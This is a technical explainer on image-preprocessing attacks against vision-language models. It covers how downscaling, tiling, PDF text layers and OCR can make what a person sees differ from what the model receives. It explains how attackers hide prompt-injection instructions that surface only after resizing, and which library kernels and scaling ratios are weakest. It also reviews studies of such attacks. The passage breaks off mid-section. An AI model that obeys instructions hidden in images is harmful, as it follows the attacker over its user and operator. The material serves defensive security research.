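# Image preprocessing attacks on vision-language models: scaling, cropping, typographic text and OCR

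## What happens to an image between upload and model

Preprocessing is everything software does to an image between upload and a model's image encoder, the component that turns pixels into numbers the model can use. Most of it exists to save money and computing time, and users rarely see any of it. Image preprocessing attacks exploit these steps to target vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and answer in text or by calling tools. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's recent GPT models and Google's Gemini are VLMs.

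The presentation view is the image as the person sees it on screen. The model view is the image, tiles or extracted text that the model receives after preprocessing. The two views are similar for an ordinary photo, but an attacker can deliberately make them differ. For instance, an image-scaling attack uses an image that shows one thing at full size and another after downscaling. Downscaling reduces an image to fewer pixels by computing each new pixel from some of the old ones. Researchers have carried out attacks of this kind on commercial assistants as well as in the laboratory.

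The attacker usually wants to deliver a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions placed in material the model processes so that the model follows them instead of its user or operator (the company that deploys the assistant). VLMs are vulnerable to this because they receive the user's question and the image's contents as one sequence of tokens, the units they compute on, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates the user's request from a request shown in the image.

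### One photographed page, step by step

Suppose someone photographs a printed letter with a phone and asks an assistant to summarise it. The camera saves an image of 3,024 × 4,032 pixels, about 12 megapixels. On the phone's screen the letter is upright and legible.

Software first has to decode the file into a grid of colour values, and different programs can decode the same file differently. Phones often store pixels in the sensor's orientation and add a metadata note that tells viewing software to rotate the picture. A decoder that ignores the note passes the image on sideways. Some formats, including PNG and WebP, can also store transparency, which photographs lack but screenshots and logos may have. A program that removes transparency must fill in a background colour. If the viewer uses white and the pipeline uses black, the same file produces two different pictures. Programs also differ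 in how they convert unusual colour formats to a standard one, though this usually changes the picture less.

The pipeline then downscales the image. The scaling ratio (β) is the original width or height divided by the downscaled one, so a β of 4 on both axes leaves one pixel for every sixteen. Detail too fine for the smaller grid disappears or turns into patterns that weren't in the original. A pipeline that needs a particular shape may also crop the image, which removes content, or pad it with blank pixels.

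An application may compress the picture again before sending it. Anthropic warns in its *Vision* guide that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read and that repeated compression makes the damage worse. Presumably compression can also damage an attacker's fine pixel pattern.

Some assistants use optical character recognition (OCR), done by a separate program or the VLM itself, to turn text in an image into machine-readable characters. If the upload is a PDF, OCR may be unnecessary, because many PDFs include a text layer of machine-readable characters that software can copy directly. That layer may differ from what the rendered page shows.

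The last step is encoding. Usually, a vision encoder converts the image into visual features, a projector translates those features into a form the language model accepts, and the language model processes them together with the user's text (Hadad, 2026, *Shape and Substance*).

### Fixed and dynamic resolution

How much of the letter survives depends heavily on the model's design. LLaVA v1.5, an earlier open VLM, resizes or pads every image to 336 × 336 pixels, so β for the letter is 12 along the long side. If the letter has fifty lines, each line gets fewer than seven pixels of height, including spacing, which is too few for small type to be legible.

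Later models such as LLaVA-NeXT use dynamic resolution. The software picks a grid of m × n cells that suits the image's proportions and cuts the image into tiles, fixed-size pieces that the encoder processes one by one or in batches. Since a single tile may show only part of an object, the software usually adds a small overview of the whole image. The model therefore receives

N = (m × n) + 1

images for each upload. As Hadad explains, a vertical phone picture commonly gets a 1 × 2 grid and so becomes three images, while a square document gets a 2 × 2 grid and becomes five. (Hadad calls the tiles "patches", a word that Anthropic and OpenAI use for much smaller blocks.)

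Tiling keeps small print legible, but it also gives one upload several model views. The overview and the tiles show the same letter at different scaling ratios, and a line of text that crosses a tile boundary reaches the encoder in two pieces. A test that checks only the overview or only the tiles misses part of what the model receives.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google document

The vendors' pages have no publication dates, so the months given here are when the pages had the content described. The published rules give the following results for the 3,024 × 4,032 letter.

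| Model and setting | Size the model receives | β |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA v1.5 | 336 × 336, padding included | 12 |
| Claude, standard tier | 952 × 1,269 | 3.2 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier (4.7 and later) | 1,659 × 2,212 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3,024 × 4,032 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | about 1,370 × 1,830 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1, "high" detail | 768 × 1,024, counted as four tiles | 3.9 |
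| Gemini 4, default | up to about 1,120 tokens; no pixel size published | unknown |

Anthropic (November 2026) accepts images of up to 8,000 pixels on a side and counts each 28 × 28-pixel block as one token. Its API shrinks any image whose long edge or total token count exceeds the limit. The limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens on the high-resolution tier, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens on the standard tier.

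An image whose sides are within the pixel limit can still exceed the token limit and be shrunk. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* (November 2026) gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1,075 × 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under 1,568 pixels, but the page would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so the standard tier reduces it to 924 × 1,307 and then pads the height to 1,316, a multiple of 28. Developers can set an option that makes the API reject oversized images instead. Even without that option, the API rejects oversized screenshots that an application returns to Claude's computer-use tools, so the application has to shrink them.

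OpenAI has moved furthest from automatic downscaling. According to its image guide as of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra keeps an image's original dimensions by default unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. The API divides the image into 32 × 32-pixel patches and rejects any image that needs more than 30,000. The letter needs 11,970, so it reaches the model at full size. A 6,000 × 6,000 image needs 35,344, so the API rejects it at the default setting and would shrink it at the "high" setting. For older models such as GPT-4.1, the API uses a tile rule. It fits the image inside a 2,048-pixel square, reduces the short side to 768 pixels, then counts the 512-pixel squares needed to cover the result.

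Defaults also change between model versions. GPT-5.4 treats an unspecified detail level as "high", while GPT-5.5 treats it as "original". Changing only the model name therefore changes the version of many large images that the model receives, so an attack or defence tested on the old model may behave differently on the new one.

Google publishes token budgets, while the other two publish pixel limits. According to Google's *Media resolution* (October 2026), an image for Gemini 3 or 4 gets about 1,120 tokens by default, 280 on the lowest setting and 2,240 on the highest. Google's documentation is less clear about tiling. According to Google Cloud's *Image understanding* (July 2026), Gemini 3 replaced the older Pan and Scan method with a "variable sequence length". But a Google developer guide from the same month describes cutting larger images into 768 × 768-pixel tiles at 258 tokens each,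 so that a 960 × 540 image makes six tiles. This rule is probably left over from earlier models, since Google Cloud assigns the 258-token figure to models before Gemini 3, but the developer guide does not limit it to them.

All three companies process PDFs as both page images and text. According to Anthropic's *PDF support* (November 2026), the system converts each page to an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it. OpenAI's *File inputs* (November 2026) describes the same pairing for models with vision. According to Google's *Document understanding* (October 2026), the software scales large pages down to at most 3,072 × 3,072 pixels and small ones up to 768 × 768, and for Gemini 3 it also passes on any text embedded in the file. For the older Gemini 2.5, the September 2026 version of Google's *Media resolution* listed page images plus OCR for scanned PDFs, and page images plus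 the embedded text for native PDFs. A photographed letter and a PDF export of the same letter can therefore be processed quite differently.

Some of the gaps in these guides matter for security. None of them specifies the resampling method, the formula that computes each new pixel and largely determines what a shrunken image shows. Anthropic comes closest to a full specification, with code for the exact target size, but the code leaves resampling to the developer's image library. None of the guides specifies what colour goes behind transparent pixels. Anthropic mentions correcting an image's orientation only in passing, and Google tells developers to check rotation themselves. For PDFs, the companies give no rule for cases where the text layer contradicts the page image. They may well handle all of this sensibly, but a developer can't work out exactly what the model receives from the documentation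 alone.

Resizing also happens outside the vendor's API. Anthropic advises developers to shrink images before upload when they don't need the detail, which also saves money. On Claude Opus 5.5, a thousand 4K images cost about $19, and a thousand 1,000 × 1,000 images cost about $5. Much of the downscaling probably happens in customers' code, with whatever method their library uses by default. Intermediaries add further steps. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models, caps the page images from its PDF processing at eight and forwards only the parsed text if the chosen model doesn't accept images.

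### Three mismatches between the views

People tend to describe all of these attacks as "hidden text in images", which runs together problems that need different tests.

Some content reaches only the model, and the user can't find it by inspecting the screen. Examples include a picture that appears only after downscaling and characters in a PDF's text layer that the rendered page doesn't display. The pipeline creates this mismatch between what the user sees and what the model receives, so changing the pipeline can remove it. Showing the user exactly what the model receives would also help, at least when a user is looking.

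In some attacks, the image reaches the model more or less intact, but the person overlooks part of its content or reads it differently. An attacker may write words in a faint colour, in tiny type or in a busy corner. The words may also be in plain sight, where a person sees them as part of the scene but the model treats them as an instruction. Most typographic attacks, which use written words in an image to mislead the model about its content or instruct it, work in one of these ways. Even a perfect preprocessing pipeline would pass these words to the model, and a preview of the model's view would show the person the same words they had already overlooked.

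A file can also contain content that the person sees but the model never receives. This mismatch gets less attention, though vendors document many cases of it. OpenAI extracts only text from Word and PowerPoint files, so embedded charts and pictures never reach the model, and its software parses no more than the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in a spreadsheet. According to Anthropic, the Claude app gives the model only the text of PDFs that are 101 to 1,000 pages long. Claude also receives only the first frame of an animation. Downscaling can remove the small print from any image. Most of these are ordinary product limits, but a dishonest author can exploit them. For example, a qualification placed in a picture inside a Word file is visible to every human reader but absent from the assistant's summary, and the user may get no sign that anything is missing.

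Downscaling that makes a new message appear in an image may also erase the original message, so the person and the model each receive content the other doesn't. When an automated agent processes the image, there may be no person looking at it. The presentation view is then what someone would have seen if they had opened the file, and an injection can go unnoticed even if it is visible.

### The usual threat model

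In the usual threat model, the attacker controls the image but not the user's prompt, the model or the pipeline. They put the image somewhere such as a web page, an email attachment or a shared document, and an innocent user or an agent supplies it to the model. The attack succeeds only if the attacker's content survives preprocessing and the model recognises it and acts on it. An experiment that measures only whether the model can read the hidden words doesn't test whether the model would act on them.

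Whether the attacker knows the pipeline is a separate assumption. They can inspect the preprocessing code of an open model, but for a commercial one they must rely on the documentation and what they can infer from the assistant's behaviour. They may not know that an application resizes images before calling the API.

Whoever makes the image chooses its dimensions and file format, which determine which preprocessing steps run. For example, Anthropic's standard tier leaves a 1,000 × 1,000 image at its original size but shrinks a 1,920 × 1,080 one. An attacker can therefore influence whether an image is resized, and at what ratio, without being able to change the resizing code.

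Other attackers fall outside this threat model. A user who crafts an image to get forbidden answers from their own assistant also controls the prompt and has no reason to hide the image's content from themselves. Hadad studies an attacker who supplies no image but runs a program on the victim's computer that infers properties of a private image from how long a local VLM takes to process it.

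## What sampling theory says about downscaling

A digital image is a grid of samples, each recording the colour of a scene at one point. According to MIT CSAIL's *Resampling*, resizing means estimating the scene's colour at a new set of points, so software can't shrink an image properly just by discarding samples. The remaining samples can form a pattern that the scene never contained.

When an image is sampled at points too far apart, fine detail turns into false coarse detail, an effect called aliasing. Suppose a program shrinks a 4,000-pixel-wide image to 1,000 pixels by keeping every fourth pixel, and the image contains fine stripes that repeat every five pixels. Each kept pixel falls at a different point in the stripe pattern, and the cycle restarts after five kept pixels. The small image therefore shows stripes that repeat every five pixels, equal to twenty pixels in the original, although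 the original contains no pattern that coarse.

To avoid aliasing, the Nyquist–Shannon theorem requires a sampling rate at least twice the highest frequency in the signal, so the finest pattern needs at least two samples per repeat. With one sample every four pixels, only patterns that repeat every eight pixels or more meet this condition, and the five-pixel stripes don't. When the condition fails, several different originals fit the same samples, so the samples alone can't identify the original.

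The usual remedy for aliasing is antialiasing, which smooths away detail too fine for the smaller grid before sampling the image. Many scaling routines smooth too little or not at all, usually for speed. In ordinary photos, this can produce false patterns in brickwork and striped shirts. An attacker can arrange an image's fine detail so that the false pattern is a picture or sentence of their choice.

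### How many source pixels count

Researchers had shown that image-scaling attacks worked against many scaling algorithms before anyone explained why. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein et al., 2020) traced the weakness to a step that all the common algorithms share. Each algorithm slides a small window, called a kernel, across the source image. At every stop, it multiplies the pixels inside the window by fixed weights and adds the results to get one output pixel. The window is σ pixels wide, and its stops are β pixels apart.

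If β is larger than σ, the windows leave gaps, and the pixels in the gaps have no effect on the output. Quiring and colleagues illustrate this with a row of nine pixels and a kernel of width 2. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth source pixels, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six source pixels could have any value without changing the output.

An image has two axes, so the share r of source pixels that count is at most

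r ≤ (σₕ × σᵥ) / (βₕ × βᵥ)

where h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. Take a square image of 4,000 × 4,000 pixels, or 16 million in total. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies the single closest source pixel (σ = 1), bilinear scaling blends two along each axis (σ = 2), and bicubic scaling blends four (σ = 4).

| Kernel | Shrunk to 1,000 × 1,000 (β = 4) | Shrunk to 500 × 500 (β = 8) |
|---|---|---|
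| Nearest-neighbour, σ = 1 | at most 1/16 (1 million pixels) | at most 1/64 (250,000 pixels) |
| Bilinear, σ = 2 | at most 1/4 (4 million pixels) | at most 1/16 (1 million pixels) |
| Bicubic, σ = 4 | no restriction | at most 1/4 (4 million pixels) |

Doubling the scaling ratio β cuts the share of source pixels that affect the output to a quarter. An experiment in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) matches the formula. Lohn shrank a 100 × 100 image to 5 × 5 with a bilinear kernel, lighting up one source pixel at a time to see which ones affected a given output pixel. Only four did. Across 25 output pixels, that makes 100 of the 10,000 source pixels, or 1%, which equals the formula's 2²/20².

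The bound counts every pixel inside a window equally, so it overstates how many pixels contribute substantially to the output. Kernels usually give most of the weight to pixels near the centre of the window and very little to those at the edge. A bicubic kernel at β = 4 uses every source pixel, but a minority of them still get most of the weight, so the kernel is less safe than "no restriction" suggests.

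For the photographed letter in the previous section, LLaVA v1.5 would have a β of 12, so at most about 0.7% of the pixels would affect the downscaled image under nearest-neighbour scaling and 2.8% under bilinear. Claude's standard tier would have a β of 3.2, which raises those limits to about 10% and 39%. In its high-resolution tier, β would be 1.8 and bilinear scaling would use every pixel. The Claude figures are hypothetical because its resampling method is unpublished. GPT-6 Astra has a default β of 1, so an attacker would have nothing to exploit at this step.

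### What the attacker has to achieve

Quiring and colleagues describe the attack with three images. S is an innocent source picture, T is the target that the attacker wants the model to receive, and A is the attack image that the attacker actually sends. A has to meet two objectives:

- After downscaling, A must match the target: scale(A) ≈ T.
- At full size, A must look like the source: A ≈ S.

An attacker who only needed the right appearance could send S, and one who only needed the right output could send T. The difficulty of achieving both with one file depends on the share r. If only one pixel in sixteen counts, the attacker can set those pixels to produce T and leave the rest showing S. At normal viewing size, the altered pixels look like faint speckle, if they are visible at all. As r grows, T starts to become visible in the full-size image.

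The paper's running example hides one photograph in another. With σ = 1, the hidden picture is invisible at β = 4, but at β = 1.3 the attack image is an obvious mixture of the two, and at β = 1 the attack fails. Widening the kernel also exposes the hidden picture. In this example, at β = 4, a kernel of width 2 (r = 1/4) is enough to make it visible, and a kernel of width 4 forces the attacker to alter every pixel. Bilinear scaling is still vulnerable at larger ratios, because they reduce r. In the paper's user study, participants missed most attack images once β passed 5.

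The attacker influences β by choosing the size of the upload, while whoever wrote the resizing code normally chooses the kernel. The number of ignored pixels grows with the square of β, so capping upload dimensions helps a little because it also caps β.

The attacker also has to know the scaling algorithm and the exact output size. Popular libraries offer only a handful of algorithms, so Quiring and colleagues don't treat secrecy as protection and assume the attacker knows both the algorithm and the size.

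### Kernel widths in OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow

Most image pipelines rely on a few libraries for resizing. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three of them and recorded the kernel width of each algorithm:

| Algorithm | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not listed | 6β |
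| Area averaging | β | β | β |

An algorithm with a fixed kernel width in this table starts skipping pixels as soon as the scaling ratio β exceeds that width, which can leave it open to attack. Pillow's kernels widen with β, except for nearest-neighbour. Two functions that both do "bilinear" scaling can therefore behave very differently under attack, and a security review that records only the algorithm's name misses this difference.

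The table dates from 2020, and only some of the defaults have changed since. OpenCV's resize function still uses bilinear interpolation by default, according to *Geometric Image Transformations* in the version 5.0 documentation. The same page recommends area averaging for shrinking images because it generally looks best, with no mention of security.

TensorFlow also still defaults to bilinear interpolation without antialiasing. It has an antialiasing option that widens the kernel when an image shrinks, but the developer has to turn it on. According to TensorFlow's reference page, the same is true of the separate resize function in Keras, the higher-level interface that many developers use.

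Pillow 6.0 had the safest kernels of the three libraries but the least safe default, because its resize function used nearest-neighbour scaling unless the caller specified another method. Pillow's next major version changed the default to bicubic, according to its release notes, *7.0.0 (2020-01-02)*. Nearest-neighbour is still compulsory for palette images and images with one bit per pixel. Whoever makes a file chooses how it stores colour, and can therefore force a pipeline that shrinks such files directly to use the weakest kernel. Converting every upload to full colour before resizing prevents this.

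PyTorch's image library, torchvision, has always antialiased Pillow images when resizing them in bilinear or bicubic mode, but by default it used not to antialias tensors, the numerical arrays that models compute on. PyTorch's documentation announced that version 0.17 would antialias both, and the release notes, which Safety CLI reproduces, confirm the change. A project that pins an older version still has the old behaviour, so a developer could reintroduce the weakness there by resizing images after converting them to tensors instead of before.

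Lohn reached the same ranking in October 2020, finding TensorFlow and OpenCV vulnerable by default and Pillow harder to attack. Unlike Quiring and colleagues, he attributes Pillow's resistance to shrinking images over several steps. Pillow's release notes fit their explanation better than his, because the notes describe two-step resizing as a way to save time, and it is off by default in the main resize function.

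### Why wider kernels resist the attack

If a kernel's width is 2β, as in Pillow's bilinear scaling, β cancels out of the bound, which is (2β)²/β² = 4 at every ratio. A value above 1 means that the windows overlap, and here each source pixel contributes to about four output pixels. For Pillow's bicubic kernel the figure is 16. The attacker gains nothing by uploading a larger image, because the kernel grows with it. The overlap also makes the attack harder, because altering a pixel to correct one output changes neighbouring outputs too.

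Area averaging cuts the source into non-overlapping blocks β pixels wide and high and replaces each block with its average, so every pixel counts once and equally. Suppose an attacker wants a 4 × 4 block of light grey pixels with brightness 200 (0 is black and 255 is white) to come out dark, at 50. Under nearest-neighbour scaling, they only have to darken one pixel by 150. Under area averaging, they have to remove 16 × 150 = 2,400 units of brightness from the block. Turning a pixel completely black removes only 200, so they have to change at least twelve of the sixteen. The block then looks dark at full size too, because a person viewing fine detail from a normal distance also sees roughly its average.

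This argument has a limit that matters more for VLMs than for the image classifiers of 2020. With averaging, the change an attacker must make to the source is proportional to the change they want in the output. A ten-unit shift in the output requires only a ten-unit average shift in the source, which is easy to overlook. A classifier would probably ignore such a faint change, but a model that reads low-contrast text might not. The words would then be about equally faint in the source and the downscaled image, and no choice of kernel would solve the problem.

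Wide kernels also have drawbacks. They take longer because they process more pixels, and uniform averaging can blur detail that the model needs. Averaging dilutes the altered pixels but doesn't remove them, so they still add a little noise to the result. Quiring and colleagues therefore also propose a filter that reconstructs the vulnerable pixels from their neighbours before scaling.

### Different pictures that become identical

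The converse of an image-scaling attack is also possible. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) construct pairs of images that differ visibly at full size and have different correct answers to the same question, but become bit-for-bit identical after resizing. In one pair, the first image contains three marks and the second contains two. When asked how many marks there are, the model receives the same pixel values for both images.

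Their aim was to measure whether a model that gets a visual question wrong reasoned badly or never received the evidence, since its output doesn't show which. Proving that the evidence is missing requires two inputs that are exactly equal, because a good enough model could in principle detect any difference between them, however small.

The construction uses some linear algebra. Before rounding, a resize is a linear map K: each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels. If x is an image and D is a change to it, then

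K(x + D) = Kx + KD.

A change D disappears in the resize if KD = 0. The set of such changes is the null space of K. When downscaling, this set always includes nonzero changes, because K has more inputs than outputs. A row that shrinks from 4,000 pixels to 1,000 has at least 3,000 independent directions in which it can change without affecting the result.

Pixel values are whole numbers, however, and most null-space patterns contain values that aren't. When Cakiroglu and colleagues computed 72 such patterns with ordinary decimals and rounded them, about 1% of the output values no longer matched, and no pair was identical. They therefore search for whole-number patterns from the start, using the fact that common resizing code stores its weights as integers, which makes K an exact integer map.

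Their existence theorem shows that, for every downscaler of this kind and any ratio greater than 1, a sufficiently wide image has nonzero whole-number patterns that the resize maps exactly to zero. But an 8-bit pixel can't change by more than 255, so patterns with larger entries don't fit in an 8-bit image. Bicubic scaling at a ratio of 2 has a pattern whose largest entry is 3. For Lanczos scaling at the same ratio, the largest entry is always at least 63,150. At a ratio of 1.5, it exceeds five billion for bicubic, bilinear and Lanczos alike.

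A second theorem gives the consequence for the model. Suppose that a verifier, a model that judges whether a statement about an image is correct, accepts the statement with probability p. If both images reach it in the same form, p is the same for both. The statement is true of one image and false of the other, so the verifier's average accuracy over the pair is

½ × (p + (1 − p)) = ½

whatever p is. Longer reasoning, a second look at the same input and a vote over many attempts all start from the same numbers, so none of them can raise the average above one half. The theorem assumes that the image has no other route to the model. Where a pipeline sends both tiles and an overview, the two pictures must match in every one of them. That is harder to arrange but not impossible: for VisualPRM-8B, which receives nine tiles and a thumbnail, all 20 attempted pairs matched throughout.

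The measurements agree with the theorem. Cakiroglu and colleagues built 45 pairs of images across three models, and every pair was identical after preprocessing, while none of 147 control attempts produced an identical pair. They also compared the logits, the raw scores from which a model picks its answer, for 18 pairs (eight on Qwen2.5-VL and ten on LLaVA-1.5), and the difference was exactly zero in every pair. The systems they tested for deciding when a model should reason longer mostly failed to detect that more reasoning couldn't help. In a further test of 80 pairs, a router based on the verifier's own confidence triggered more reasoning on every pair under the study's main rule. A new crop at higher resolution can recover the lost detail, but the study always cropped the centre of the image, which helped on only 13 of the 80 pairs.

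They also checked 20 resize configurations taken from released models, all with bicubic scaling. The construction works for the 17 that shrink the image by a whole-number ratio (2, 3, 4 or 6) and is impossible for the other 3, which have ratios of 1.5 or 2.5. Fractional ratios aren't necessarily safe, though, because a bilinear kernel permits collisions even at a ratio of 3.01. Two of the three impossible cases, for Fuyu and Idefics2, also use image sizes that don't match the models' default behaviour. The impossibility results cover only changes that vanish before rounding, so two images could still end up identical because rounding erases the difference.

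Collisions of this exact kind are probably very rare in ordinary pictures. None of the 200 benchmark images in the study had a native size that gave a whole-number ratio. After resizing them to suitable dimensions, Cakiroglu and colleagues got 48 matching pairs at their main contrast setting, and the marks were clearly legible in only 8. JPEG compression on the way to the model can also break the match. An attacker chooses the picture and its dimensions, so these obstacles matter less to them, but they still need the pixels to arrive unchanged. The study tested Pillow and torchvision and left OpenCV and TensorFlow to future work.

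### Why area averaging permits collisions

Area averaging is one of the best protections against hidden content, but collisions are also easiest to find with it. Pillow's version, the box filter, had collisions at every ratio where the researchers could reproduce the library's arithmetic exactly, with patterns whose largest entry was 1.

These findings are consistent because the two attacks have opposite requirements. To hide a message, the attacker must change the average of a block, which takes a large and visible total change. A collision requires keeping the average the same, so the attacker only has to raise some pixels and lower others by equal amounts. For example, a block with alternating pixels of 100 and 200 looks striped at full size but has the same average as a plain grey block of solid 150.

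Quiring and colleagues' bound measures how many pixels influence the result, not how much information survives. Under area averaging, every pixel influences the result, but sixteen numbers are still reduced to one. A better kernel can change which details disappear, but it can't keep all of them. A developer who needs the model to receive the detail a person sees has to avoid shrinking the image or supply closer crops of the parts that matter.

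When two images collide, the arithmetic also predicts the model's behaviour, because identical inputs produce identical odds for every answer. It is much less useful for predicting how the model responds to content that appears after downscaling. Quiring et al. and Lohn counted an attack as successful when an image classifier recognised the hidden picture. For a prompt injection to succeed, the VLM must also read words that may be small and noisy and then obey them, and neither β nor σ predicts whether it will.

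## Laboratory experiments on image-scaling attacks

The first image-scaling experiments targeted classifiers, programs that give a picture a label such as "sheep" or "wolf". Experiments that hide instructions for VLMs in images date from 2025 and 2026, and their results are much less settled.

### Classifiers in 2019 and 2020

In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the attack and first tried it with full knowledge of the pipeline. Their test image looked like a sheep at 672 × 224 pixels and like a wolf at 224 × 224, the input size of their classifier, GoogLeNet, so it shrank threefold along one axis only. The attack worked with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in all three machine-learning frameworks they examined (Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch). They didn't verify it for area averaging or Lanczos scaling, but warned that this did not mean those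 methods were safe.

They then attacked the commercial image-recognition services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. They did not know in advance how each service resized images, but they could infer its scaling method and input size from its answers within minutes. For the main test, they hid the same sheep image in 935 photographs from 17 other categories. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave every attack image the top label "sheep" or "goat". Azure, which returns tags and descriptions instead, tagged more than 60% of the images "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began fixing it. Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

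The 935-image test recorded the services' answers but did not measure what people noticed. Xiao and colleagues also list conditions that can spoil the attack. Cropping, blurring or rotating the image before the resize interferes with it, unless the attacker knows about the step and can compensate. A dark picture is hard to hide in a white one because the altered pixels show up as dots. Web browsers also resize pictures, so a page that displays an attack image at reduced size may reveal the hidden picture to the viewer.

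Quiring and colleagues tested both human viewers and a classifier. They paired each of 600 source photographs with a hidden picture of something else and divided the pairs evenly among five ranges of scaling ratio between 2 and 10. The classifier, VGG19, takes 224 × 224 pixel images. They counted an attack as successful if VGG19's five most likely labels for the shrunken attack image and its five for the hidden picture shared at least one label.

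The classifier recognised the hidden picture in nearly every attack, whichever library did the scaling. The lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear scaling. Judged by success rate alone, Pillow would look almost as vulnerable as OpenCV and TensorFlow.

Thirty-six people each viewed three full-size attack images per range of scaling ratios and chose what they could see from three options: the source, the hidden picture and something unrelated. Most attack images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow went unnoticed once the ratio passed 5. Participants always spotted the hidden picture in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, but Pillow's nearest-neighbour scaling stayed vulnerable. Quiring and colleagues then tried to make the attack on Pillow less visible by limiting how many pixels it could change freely. None of 120 bilinear attempts succeeded and only one of 120 bicubic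 attempts did, in an image with obvious traces of the hidden picture.

The study may overstate how often people would notice such images in daily use, because the hidden picture was one of the answer choices, a hint that an assistant's users don't get.

A ratio above 5 was easy to reach with a 224-pixel classifier, since any image more than 1,120 pixels wide and high exceeds it. It is harder to reach with current VLMs. Under Anthropic's published rules, the largest accepted upload, 8,000 × 8,000 pixels, would shrink by a factor of about 7 on the standard tier and 4 on the high-resolution tier.

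### Pictures with a second image in their coarse structure

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution Attack*, created pictures that look like one thing, such as a guitar, at 512 × 512 pixels and like a dog at 64 × 64. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labelled both versions as intended. Over 1,000 images, the success rate across five classifiers ranged from 43.6% for InceptionV3 to 71.4% for ResNet-50. It rose for all five when the originals were 768 pixels wide. In an appendix, they also tested three models that handle text, with success rates of 33.3% for CLIP (which matches pictures with captions), 53.7% for BLIP-2 and 63.6% for LLaVA 1.5.

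Yu and colleagues' images carry the hidden picture in broad areas of light and dark, which most kernels preserve. Shrinking the image reveals the picture by removing the fine detail on top. The earlier attack images of Xiao and Quiring instead carry it in scattered pixels that the kernel samples, so a wide kernel makes the picture hard to hide. The bound on β and σ is therefore of little use for predicting whether an image like Yu and colleagues' will work.

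The effect requires a lot of shrinking, though. The classifiers' standard preprocessing resized every image to between 224 and 384 pixels. After that step alone, the classifiers still gave 65% to 90% of the originals the intended full-size label. The dog appeared because the researchers had shrunk the image to 64 pixels beforehand. Yu and colleagues say the images also deceive people, but all their measurements come from software.

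People may notice the coarse image in a full-size picture more easily than the models do. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, gave eleven VLMs 112 pictures with a word or an object hidden in this way, which a person can find by squinting or stepping back. At full size, no model found more than 5.36% of the hidden words or objects, or more than 10.71% when the question included the answer. When the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models found 91% to 100%.

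The effect of shrinking an image depends on the model. In *SemVink*, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all improved greatly when images were shrunk. But *Now You See the Hate* (2026) repeated the test with the small model Qwen2-VL-2B, which found 17.0% of the hidden content at full size and 2.7% at 64 pixels.

Training may also make shrinking matter less for these pictures. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) describes a way to train models to read such "squint-visible" text in the original image. If that works widely, models will read the words whether or not the image is shrunk.

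### Chameleon's results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports very high success rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial VLM. Their program alters a large image (4,368 × 4,368 pixels, for example), sends it to the model and uses the answer to choose the next alteration. They call the attack "adaptive" because it responds to the model's answers, not because it takes a defence into account. They used 20 images and ran 100 trials with each of two search methods.

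The abstract reports a success rate of 84.5%, against 32.1% for static attacks, which ignore the model's answers. The paper's tables list higher rates for the two search methods, 87% and 91%. No table covers the static attacks, so the 32.1% has no visible source. The abstract also claims that the attack cut decision accuracy in multi-step tasks by over 45%, but no table supports this. The paper does include a table of "decision manipulation" rates, but it repeats the 87% and 91%.

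The efficiency figures are inconsistent. The faster method took 23.4 rounds on average, and each round needs at least one call to the model, but Zeeshan and Satti report 12.47 calls per trial. They also report an average of 26 seconds per call and 127 seconds per successful attack, enough time for about five calls.

Zeeshan and Satti are also unclear about what counted as a success. In one place they mean that the attacker's prompt or goal took effect, and in another they include unintended classifications and responses. The search starts from random noise, and they don't explain how a few dozen rounds could turn it into a readable instruction. In many of the successes, noise may just have changed the model's answer, which is a familiar weakness of image models and doesn't require hidden text.

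The results also cannot be attributed to scaling, because there is no control with the attack images at full size. Zeeshan and Satti apparently shrank the images themselves, since they compared three scaling methods and Google's documentation describes no way to choose one. Success ranged from 86% to 92% across the methods. Bicubic scaling was the easiest to attack by a small margin, although it should be the hardest because it has the widest kernel of the three.

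They call the alterations imperceptible based on a pixel-distance formula, but did not test this on people. Their figures convert directly to the peak signal-to-noise ratio that Quiring and colleagues used, where a higher value means a closer match. The averages for the two search methods are about 21 and 23 decibels, and the worst case is 13. Quiring and colleagues treated values above 25 as a strong match and values below 15 as a failed attack.

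Zeeshan and Satti acknowledge that one model and 20 images are a narrow basis. Given the other problems, neither 87% nor 91% is a reliable estimate of how often image-scaling attacks succeed against VLMs.

### Scale-Induced Semantic Shift

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a much more careful test in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They combined 30 short instructions with 10 heavily textured scenes, such as a coral reef and a field of dry grass, to get 300 images of 512 × 512 pixels. They finalized all 300 before showing any to the four closed models they tested, so the results don't depend on tuning the images to those models.

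The researchers asked each model to describe every image and say what text it could see, at full size (512 pixels) and again after shrinking it. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, then compared the descriptions with the hidden instruction without seeing the image. An attack counted as successful only if the tested model missed the instruction at full size and reported it after shrinking.

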